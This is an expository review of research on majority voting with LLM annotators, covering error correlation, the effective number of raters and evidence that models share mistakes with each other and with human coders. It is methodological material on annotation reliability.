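Many teams have a panel vote on each label, and the usual argument for this goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives a version in which voters choose between two options, and each has the same probability, above one half, of picking the better one. If they vote independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

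A majority vote needs some independence among raters to be more accurate than a single rater. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes a case in which all voters receive the same signal, so a majority of any size is right only as often as one voter. The next table shows less extreme cases, using the difficulty and bias examples above, with every rater 80% accurate.

| Source of errors | Error correlation | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Unlimited raters |
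|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 89.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Half the items are hard | 0.14 | 85.6% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Shared bias on 10% of items | 0.44 | 86.9% | 89.9% | 90% |

When hard items are the only cause of shared mistakes, adding raters keeps improving accuracy, though slowly, because each rater is still right more often than wrong on every item. A shared bias limits accuracy, however many raters with that bias are added.

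Kohli used the theorem to assess nine models that judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli measured difficulty by how much they disagreed. If the models had erred independently on items of similar difficulty, their majority should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. The true share could be larger, since models may struggle with items that people find easy, but shared difficulty could explain most of the shortfall only if the measure of difficulty were very poor.

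The table also shows that the effective number of raters does not predict how well a majority vote will do. With three raters, the biased panel has the smaller effective number (1.6 against 2.3) but the more accurate majority. Even panels with identical correlations can differ greatly. Here are three ways in which nine raters can each be 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.375 between every pair and thus an effective number of 2.25:

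- On 36 items in 100, five raters are wrong, and chance decides which five. The majority is right on 64 items.
- On 40 items, everyone guesses. The majority is right on 80 items on average.
- On 36 items, four randomly chosen raters are wrong, and on another 4 items all nine are wrong. The majority is right on 96 items.

The average error and its variance are the same in all three panels, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the raters are wrong at once. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of research on the theorem, notes that pairwise correlations in general do not determine this accuracy, and that negative correlation can help. If three raters each get a different 20 items in 100 wrong, r is −0.25, the effective number is 6 and the majority is always right. However, raters that work in similar ways are unlikely to make their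 mistakes on entirely different items. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* describes negative correlation as very unlikely for diagnostic tests with similar procedures.

Hossain and colleagues found in an experiment that the effective number can rise while the majority's decisions become less reliable. They reversed some of the reference labels so that a group of raters with a similar bias would be wrong together. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An average over all pairs can fall in this way when raters outside the group get those items right.

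The effective number also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the labels of 32 models with those of many people on three sets of items. The 32 models were worth about two independent votes when scored on whether each label matched a single correct answer. They were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per item for estimating how people's answers divide among the possible labels. The figure was 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied the models' errors were.

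## Evidence that different models make the same mistakes

Adding models from other companies improves a panel only if they make mistakes on different items. Researchers have tested this on multiple-choice questions, judgements about pairs of sentences and real coding tasks. In most of these tests, models from different companies shared far more mistakes than independent raters would.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

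The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models. It uses answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. It measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. It leaves out questions that both got right because any two good models share many correct answers.

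Each question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

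These chance rates are probably too low. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who missed a question would probably favour the same ones. Without human answers for comparison, it's unclear how much of the gap between 33% and 60% is specific to models.

Some pairs are harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, so using both as raters would have been effectively the same as using one. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

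A third test in the same study is closer to text coding. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too harshly, every model will seem too generous.

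More accurate models shared more errors in all three tests. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Being from the same company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared base architecture added 8.

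Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance term, for questions with n options, is

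c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Unlike kappa, CAPA estimates chance agreement from how often each model is right, so two models don't count as similar merely because both are accurate. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653, and if the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.42. For a yes-or-no code and two equally accurate raters that give definite labels, CAPA is identical to the error correlation r.

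Goel and colleagues also tested whether models rate similar models more favorably. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to 8,707 questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got more questions right on a multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). An LLM verifier is therefore likely to accept wrong labels when it would have made the same mistakes.

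Both studies used models that are now old, such as Llama 3.1 from 2024. Multiple-choice exams also differ from coding, where the rater applies written definitions to a text.

### Nine models and a hundred people per item

Kohli's study used nine models from seven companies, all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

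Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three collections, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Raters judge how two sentences are related in MNLI and SNLI, and pick the better of two explanations in AlphaNLI. Each item had 100 human labels, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct. Kohli added a fourth test, RewardBench, in which models choose the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

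| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of raters, out of 9 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote is right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Prediction for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The effective number is close to two in every column, although the majority vote's accuracy ranges from 72% to 93%. The gap between actual and predicted accuracy is 22 points on MNLI and about 7 on RewardBench, mainly because the models are more accurate on RewardBench and so make fewer mistakes that they could share.

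On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, the models all chose the same wrong label. They were therefore unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas with independent errors a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from wrongly answering "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the items.

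The main reason for caution is that many of these items are ambiguous. At least 80% of the people agreed on a label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so some of the models' "mistakes" are readings that many people shared. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 clearer items, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items that had divided people to a similar degree, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between models. This reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06.

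For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8 independent raters on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which correspond to average error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 by the effective-number formula. The collections record only how many of the 100 people chose each label, so Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing ten labels at random from those totals for each item. Labels drawn this way can be wrong together only because an item is hard or ambiguous, not because particular people tend to misread the same kind of sentence. Real panels would probably be worth fewer independent raters, especially if their members had trained together, so the figures show only that people would have an advantage over the models if they didn't share habits of misreading.

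### What 32 models are worth

Li and colleagues used the same three collections with 32 models. Their estimates range from about two raters to six and a half because they used the same labels to answer three different questions.

The lowest figures, 1.97 to 2.23, come from Kohli's method. More than tripling the size of the panel therefore added almost nothing.

Li and colleagues got the middle figures, 2.3 to 3.8, by measuring the squared difference between the proportions of models and of people that chose each label, then calculating how many randomly chosen human labels per item would give the same error. If the models' errors kept the same pattern, even an unlimited number of models would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

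This figure can be low even when every model gives the most popular answer. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels, and all 32 models choose the first. The models' squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, while a single human label drawn at random has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. The 32 models together are then worth 0.54 / 0.26, or about two human labels. A low figure is a problem for a team that wants to know how readers differ, but not necessarily for one that wants a single label per item.

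The highest figures, 4.2 to 6.5, measure how varied the models' departures from the human proportions are. The formula resembles the one for the effective number, but it uses the average of the squared correlations, and squaring makes moderate correlations much smaller. If every pair of 32 raters had a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary formula would give 2.4 and the squared version 5.4. The measure ignores how large the errors are and whether they cancel out, so a panel can score well and still be far from the human proportions. For ordinary coding with one correct label per item, the estimate of about two is the relevant one.

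Both studies used the same collections, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of text. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a different set of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least 50 people. The three estimates were 1.7, 1.5 and 2.8, all lower than before.

### Diagnosing students' mistakes

The closest test to ordinary research coding is by Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*. They took transcripts of online maths tutoring in which a student had given a wrong or incomplete answer, and coded the reason. The codebook has five codes:

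- **Uncertainty**: the student says they don't know, or reports a technical problem.
- **Misattribution**: the student uses numbers from a different problem.
- **Operator selection**: the student multiplies, for example, when the problem calls for division.
- **Conceptual gap**: the student has a wrong mathematical idea, such as that any number times zero is itself.
- **Procedural slip**: the student has the right method but makes an error in carrying it out.

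A sixth label, "not applicable", is for transcripts that don't contain enough information. Two researchers who had practiced on more than 500 examples separately coded 100 new transcripts. Their kappa was 0.588, and they settled their 29 disagreements without seeing any model's labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then coded the same transcripts. These mid-2026 models are the most recent in the studies discussed here.

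| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One researcher with the other | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with the researchers' consensus | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the consensus | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with the consensus | 0.597 |
| Majority of the three models with the consensus | 0.568 |
| GPT with Gemini | 0.781 |
| GPT with Claude | 0.770 |
| Gemini with Claude | 0.755 |

A researcher who saw only the last three rows would think the coding was fairly reliable. A stronger setting did not close the gap, since Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning reached an agreement of 0.594 with the consensus.

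The three models erred in the same direction. Whatever the correct code was, their most common mistake was to diagnose a conceptual gap. They did so in 61% of their labels for transcripts showing a procedural slip, though the sample contained only six of these. The 21 transcripts that the researchers had labelled "not applicable" provide better evidence. The models gave them that label only 40% of the time and diagnosed a conceptual gap 35% of the time. In one, a student states two steps of a division before the recording becomes too unclear to make out the final answer, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

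The three models agree with one another at a kappa of about 0.77. If kappas behave roughly like correlations, and the consensus is always right, models with independent errors should agree at only about 0.3 (for example, 0.524 × 0.597). The higher figure could mean that the models share mistakes, or that they are very accurate and the consensus is poor. In the second case, the consensus would have to be less accurate than either researcher seems to be from their agreement with each other, which is possible only if the researchers also shared mistakes. So either the models or the researchers must have correlated errors, but the kappas alone don't prove that the models do. Cases like the interrupted division suggest that many of the correlated errors are the models', because the codebook has a label for missing information and the models failed to use it.

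The sample is small and deliberately difficult. Cohn and colleagues chose extra transcripts that a model had provisionally given one of the three most easily confused codes, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary transcripts. The models' agreement with the consensus is also not much worse than a person's would be. A rough formula for comparing a rater with the average of two others gives about 0.66 for a third researcher as good as the first two. That is within the 95% intervals for Claude and Gemini and just above GPT's, which ends at 0.64.

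### Does a different company help?

Researchers often choose models from different companies, hoping the models will make different errors. Two studies compare error correlations within and between model families, where a family is all the models from one company.

| Study | Within a family | Between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli (MNLI) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SynthAVE | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Kohli had only two pairs of models from the same family, the two OpenAI models and the two Llama models, and their errors were hardly more correlated than those of models from different companies. In each of the three most similar pairs, the models came from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56).

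*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used one model from each of seven families and gave each model three prompts. Its figure of 0.53 is therefore the correlation between results from the same model under different prompts. Changing the model lowers the correlation to 0.34, so a second model adds more than a second prompt. Even so, the 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent raters.

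In this study, models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3, had to decide whether a product description supports a stated detail, contradicts it or does neither. A title that mentions a silver finish supports "colour: silver" but neither supports nor contradicts a stated weight. The models shared some mistakes of the kind Cohn and colleagues found. For instance, when a wall clock's description didn't mention an alarm, most of the models confirmed that the clock had none.

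But unanimous labels were much more reliable here than in Kohli's experiment. Two experts, one of whom could not see the earlier labels, reviewed 100 items on which all 21 raters had agreed, and neither found a mistake. The true error rate could still be about 3%, well below Kohli's 9.1%. The task probably explains much of the difference, because whether a description mentions a colour is usually less debatable than whether one sentence implies another. The audited labels had also been filtered. Another model had written each description to fit an intended label, and the experts reviewed only items on which the majority vote matched that label. Correlated errors do less damage when errors are rare, so a team can't judge the reliability of unanimous labels from the error correlation alone.

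Whether two models agree may depend more on their size than on who developed them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models from six families, mostly dating from 2024, compare replies to hateful posts. When the models judged which of two replies to the same post argued more coherently, OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.76 with the larger Llama 3.3 70B and 0.46 with OLMo 2 7B, a small model from its own family. OLMo 2 32B's kappa with the experts was 0.21.

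Across the four qualities that the models judged, OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. These figures measure agreement rather than correlation between errors, so they don't directly show a shared bias, and the way Alali and colleagues built the expert labels may exaggerate the gap. The models compared pairs of replies, but the experts had scored each reply separately, and the researchers counted equal scores as a tie, which happened in about half of the pairs. Models that usually pick a winner will agree with one another and disagree with such labels. When the models also scored replies one at a time, OLMo's average kappa was 0.12 with the other models and 0.06 with the experts, and it agreed more with the other model than with the experts in only 50 of 124 comparisons. But part of that drop occurred because several models gave every reply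 the same score, which makes their kappa with any other rater zero.

### Models that barely agree

That last effect also explains most of the clearest apparent counterexample. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three models read chatbots' answers to mental health questions and decide whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, seek medical care, or get a laboratory test or see a specialist. Average kappa was only 0.118.

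The three models were small models from 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One of them, a Llama model, coded nearly every answer as yes on the first two questions, and its kappa with the other models was close to zero. The other two, Qwen and OLMo, had a kappa of 0.48 on managing the problem at home and 0.375 on tests and specialists. The low average therefore comes largely from the Llama model.

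Liu and colleagues had no human labels for these questions, so nobody can tell whether the models' errors were correlated. Low agreement is weak evidence of useful independence, because a rater that answers at random also agrees with others only at chance level. The result fits the finding that weaker models share fewer mistakes. It also shows a risk of relying on a single model, since Qwen and OLMo gave opposite results, both statistically significant, on whether patients who wrote with little detail were more likely to be advised to seek care than those who wrote with more.

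### Why models might share mistakes

Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Overlapping training data.** Companies train on much of the same public text, so a common misconception in that text can reach every model.
- **Distillation.** A company may train a model on the output of another model, which can pass on the other model's errors.
- **Similar post-training.** After the initial training, companies use human ratings and worked examples to shape how a model responds. If raters everywhere prefer a confident diagnosis to "not enough information", models from different companies will learn the same habit.
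- **Converging capability.** As models improve, they all solve the easier items, and the mistakes that remain are on the same difficult ones.

The evidence is strongest for a link between capability and shared errors, which both leaderboard studies found. This link has several possible explanations. The questions that good models still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option, or good models may have learned from more similar data. Some answer keys are also wrong, so two accurate models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because it accounted for little of the correlation when Kohli shuffled the errors.

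The evidence on data and post-training is indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. Either cause would produce this pattern. Company, architecture, accuracy and other known features of the models together explained between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs of models. Comparing finished models can't separate the causes, because models from one company usually share data, design and post-training. A direct test would be to train models that differ in only one of these and compare their errors.

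The same paper cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers than other models. That work concerns variety within one model, so it makes it plausible that post-training makes different models more alike, but does not show it. Distillation could explain pairs such as text-unicorn and Palmyra, but so could an unannounced common base model. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, and the stronger model gained more when the two had differed to begin with. That experiment tested how much the stronger model can learn from the weaker one, not whether it picks up the weaker model's mistakes.

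A team is unlikely to remove shared errors by varying how it asks the question. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the models' answers, and the effective number on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Li and colleagues changed the order of the answer options for one model at a time. This altered some of its labels, but in 86 of 91 cases the new labels remained more closely associated with the other models' labels than they would have been after random changes of the same kind.

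Models may also make the same mistakes because they are given the same material. Cohn and colleagues gave all three models the same codebook and 17 worked examples. If the examples made conceptual gaps seem more common or easier to infer than they are, every model would have picked up the same bias. A team can check for this by rerunning the models with different examples, which would cost little.

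### When both coders are models

Shared mistakes are hardest to detect when a project has no human labels. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are mostly AI agents, to find out when posts about outside events turn into claims about AI agents as a group. Qwen3.5-397B coded 1,706 posts. To test reliability, Claude Sonnet separately coded 100 of them, replacing the hand-coded set that Cha and Kim had originally planned.

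Kappa was 0.72 for whether a post speaks for AI agents as a group and 0.70 for whether it says they share a situation. It fell to 0.41 for whether the post says what agents are owed or threatened by. It was 0.37 for the main outcome, a "strong" identity claim that combines several of these codes. Claude confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims Qwen had found in the sample, and added none.

Cha and Kim had predicted that news such as a benchmark release would lead to claims about the agents' status. Instead, Qwen coded 19 of the 21 strong claims in such posts as describing a threat to agents, compared with 5 of 9 in posts that weren't about events. Cha and Kim suggest that the two coding models may have partly caused this result, because both learned from text in which discussions of AI safety are common and so might code any post about a new capability as describing a threat. They call their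 comparison of the two models "a consistency check, not a validity check" and treat the result as tentative.

The low kappa for strong claims does not rule out such a bias. Two raters can disagree about how much evidence a strong claim requires and still both be too quick to see threats in the posts they accept. Cha and Kim say that a third model from another company and a sample coded by experts would help. The third model would be the weaker check because it would probably have learned from many of the same discussions of AI safety.

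## Errors that models and humans share

A sample coded by people reveals a model's mistakes only where the people do not make the same ones. Human and model errors can coincide for several reasons:

- **An ambiguous text or rule.** Both have to guess, and one wrong answer may be the more tempting.
- **A misleading cue.** A long answer or an alarming word can sway both.
- **Habits learned from people.** Models train on human writing and can pick up human biases from it.
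- **Published labels.** A model may have seen the human labels during training and may repeat them, mistakes included.
- **Labels shown to people first.** A reviewer who sees the model's label may simply accept it.
- **Annotators who use a model.** A paid worker may paste the item into a chatbot and submit its answer.

Having people and models label separately only stops reviewers from deferring to models and workers from using chatbots. Shared errors can still come from ambiguity, misleading cues, inherited habits or labels in the training data.

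### How much the errors overlap

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people and models are wrong on the same questions. They recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a chatbot is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, but would have been wrong together on only 13% if their errors were independent. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

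People are therefore a better check on a model than a second model is, but they were still wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The overlap in errors may be smaller in ordinary coding, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for both people and models, and because pooling eight datasets of unequal difficulty raises the correlation.

People's and models' errors were also correlated in two studies of other tasks. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models judged whether images were genuine or AI-generated. Correctness correlated at 0.26–0.34 between people and a model and at 0.66–0.84 between models. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or rely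 on different information did not reliably change this correlation.

Models and humans can find the same items hard but make different mistakes on them. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models did better on features that human coders agreed about more (r = 0.61). But most of the models marked features as present too often, while the humans did so too rarely. On a yes-or-no code, errors in opposite directions produce disagreement, which a researcher can see. A text that pushes both towards the same wrong answer is more damaging because it produces no disagreement, so the error is harder to notice.

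### Cues and habits that mislead both

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a rater who has to choose the better of two chatbot answers and picks the longer, worse one. A second rater, human or model, then checks that choice. If length also sways the second rater, they will approve the choice, and so will a third rater with the same bias.

When checkers share a bias, their agreement can justify much less confidence in a label. Suppose 80% of first labels are right, and a checker approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise the odds that a label is right from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 97%. But if a shared bias makes the checkers approve 90% of wrong labels as well, their approvals provide no information, and the probability stays at 80%.

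Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish between inspecting a label and obtaining a new one, and identify when a new label can settle a question that further inspections cannot. For example, a rater who sees the two answers in reverse order no longer has the same reason to favour the one that originally came first. Their system tracks whether approval might come from a shared bias. In tests where such a bias made inspection unreliable, this tracking reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by only 4.65% on average, compared with a system that estimated correctness and bias separately.

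Most research on such cues concerns judgements of quality, not coding with a codebook. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites work in which appeals to authority and attractive presentation swayed both human and LLM judges. In incident coding, the word "trauma" in a headline might similarly lead both a person and a model to code psychological harm even if the report describes none.

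Models may have learned some of these tendencies from people. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which models reproduced several known human biases, including anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer seen earlier. The biases were often stronger or weaker than in people, and the paper warns that similar behaviour need not come from the same process. Whatever the cause, two raters with the same bias will be wrong on the same items, so their errors will be correlated.

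### When an expert rejects the human consensus

Researchers usually assess an LLM rater by treating human labels as correct. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) instead asked an outside expert to judge the models' labels and the human labels on equal terms.

The dataset contained 2,560 messages that teachers sent to an AI platform for schools. The codebook had 72 codes for what a teacher wanted, such as grading or planning a unit, and a message could receive more than one. The three coders trained together for three rounds, discussing borderline cases and writing the code descriptions. Five models then coded the messages from the written codebook: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4o.

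Average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. The models did much worse by the usual standard, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure comes from about 285 messages that all three people coded and the human-model figure comes from 2,210. The people had also discussed conventions that the written codebook may not fully convey.

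The expert, a former schoolteacher with a doctorate in education, had taken no part in the coding. In each of 855 comparisons, the expert saw two sets of codes for the same message without knowing who had produced them. In 555 of these, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert chose a winner in 515 of those 555, preferring the person's codes in 51.5% and the model's in 48.5%, a difference that chance easily explains.

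The results behind that average varied by model. The expert preferred Claude Opus to a person in 58.8% of decided comparisons, Gemini in 57.8%, GPT-5.5 in 49.1%, GPT-4o in 39.8% and Claude Haiku in 37.3%. Only the results for GPT-4o and Haiku differed significantly from an even split.

The table shows how the expert treated codes that only one side had applied.

| Code | Expert sided with the person who applied it | Expert sided with the model that applied it |
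|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
| Entire lesson planning | 32% | 56% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 71% | 35% |
| Generating summative assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Tiered scaffolding | 86% | 27% |

The human coders agreed fairly well with one another on language arts skills (0.48) and lesson planning (0.50), yet the expert usually sided with the models. The pattern was similar for unit planning (0.56), but the expert saw only three cases that only a person had coded that way. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared too narrow an idea of these codes. That explains why the expert accepted the models' additional uses of the codes, but not why the expert also rejected about 70% of the cases that only a person had coded. The coders may have understood the codes differently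 from the expert, rather than too narrowly.

The expert rejected most of the models' uses of codes that depend on an unstated purpose. For example, the code "tiered scaffolding" means adapting support to students at different levels, and a request for simpler wording may or may not have that aim.

Agreement among the models did predict what people would do.

| Models that applied the code | One | Two | Three | Four | All five |
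|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which a person did too | 12.2% | 22.4% | 31.4% | 48.5% | 63.0% |

Codes that all five models applied matched a person's almost as often as another person's codes would. If two people apply equally many codes, a Jaccard similarity of 0.52 means that each applies about 68% of the other's codes. The codes on which all the models agree are probably the easier ones, however. Of the codes that people had assigned, 32% were not applied by any of the five models.

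These results depend on one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have agreed with the human coders. The study therefore shows that agreement and expert judgement can diverge, but not that the coders were wrong. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could get credit for the others in its set. For most codes, the percentages come from fewer than 20 cases or not many more. The expert may also have been influenced by a cue of the kind described above, since a fuller set of codes can look more thorough. The three models that did best applied 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders.

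The design also provides little evidence about mistakes that a person and a model share, because a code that appears in both sets gives the expert no reason to prefer one set over the other. The expert could answer that neither set was adequate and did so in only 27 of the 855 comparisons, but someone asked to choose a winner may settle for the less bad set. To find shared mistakes, an expert has to review the labels on which people and models agree.

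### Is a disagreement the model's error?

When a model's label differs from a human's, a researcher can treat the difference as the model's mistake, or treat the human label as one interpretation among several, with no automatic priority. The first reading is reasonable when trained people agree closely, the rule is clear and someone has checked the reference labels. The tiered-scaffolding results fit this reading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* supports the second reading for borderline texts, because the texts that divide people also divide models. Neither reading suits a whole codebook, since Liu and colleagues' expert preferred the human coding on some codes and the models' coding on others. A majority of models deserves no more automatic priority than a majority of people.

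Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate the two sources of error with a small human test. They used four educational tasks with ordered labels, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark. After other people had established the reference labels, two graduate students coded a small sample using the model's instructions. Xu and colleagues assume that errors the task itself causes will also appear in the work of careful people. If people are wrong on a share h of items and the model on a share m, they attribute this much of the model's error to the task:

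task error = h × m / (h + m)

The rest counts as specific to the model. If people are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 40%, the task accounts for 8 percentage points of the model's errors and the model itself for 32. Xu and colleagues calculate this split separately for small and large errors. Labels that are one step off suggest a blurred boundary, which a team might address with boundary examples. Labels that are two or more steps off suggest a misunderstood concept, which a team might address with a better definition.

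Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced the model-specific error on all four tasks, while the task error changed by less than one percentage point. Better prompts had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that some errors cannot be fixed by using a better model.

However, much of this stability comes from the formula itself. In the example, if the model's errors fall from 40% to 30%, the task error falls only from 8 to 7.5 points, whichever errors the new model has corrected. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model were wrong on the same items, so it would give the same result even if their mistakes never coincided. The main results use only 20 items per task, too few to estimate error rates precisely. The human test is still a cheap way to find out whether careful people can apply the codebook at all, but to measure shared error a team has to compare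 the mistakes item by item, as Shi and colleagues did.

### Labels the model has already seen

If a model trains on a published coded dataset, it can later reproduce the human labels from memory. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes one test for memorised text. For example, a mathematics benchmark contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age", and a model that completes it exactly from the words "Jerica is" has very likely seen it before.

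Memorised labels create correlated errors because the model learns the human mistakes along with the correct answers. Suppose published yes-or-no labels are 90% right, and a model that is right 80% of the time on new texts has memorised half of them. If its errors on new texts are independent of the human errors, it would agree with equally accurate human labels 74% of the time. On the published texts, it would agree 87% of the time and repeat 60% of the human mistakes instead of 20%. Using a held-out sample doesn't prevent this if its labels were also public.

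The texts can be public as long as the labels are not. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) tested models on tasks from published studies. The posts may well have been in the training data, but the original researchers had never released the human labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises teams to keep their own labels private until they finish the experiment. It also warns against using test items as worked examples in the prompt, because that gives the model the answers more directly.

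### People who see the model's label first

Having a person review a model's labels seems to combine the model's speed with the person's judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 paid annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each quote, either unaided or with GPT-4's suggestions.

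| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the people's majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions, and the single figures are for suggestions listed as text under the quote. GPT-4's answers were the same in both columns, so it appeared to improve only because the human labels changed. The new labels also changed the findings about motives. Unaided annotators rarely found people who said they based vaccine decisions on data, but among annotators who saw suggestions, this was one of the more common motives they recorded.

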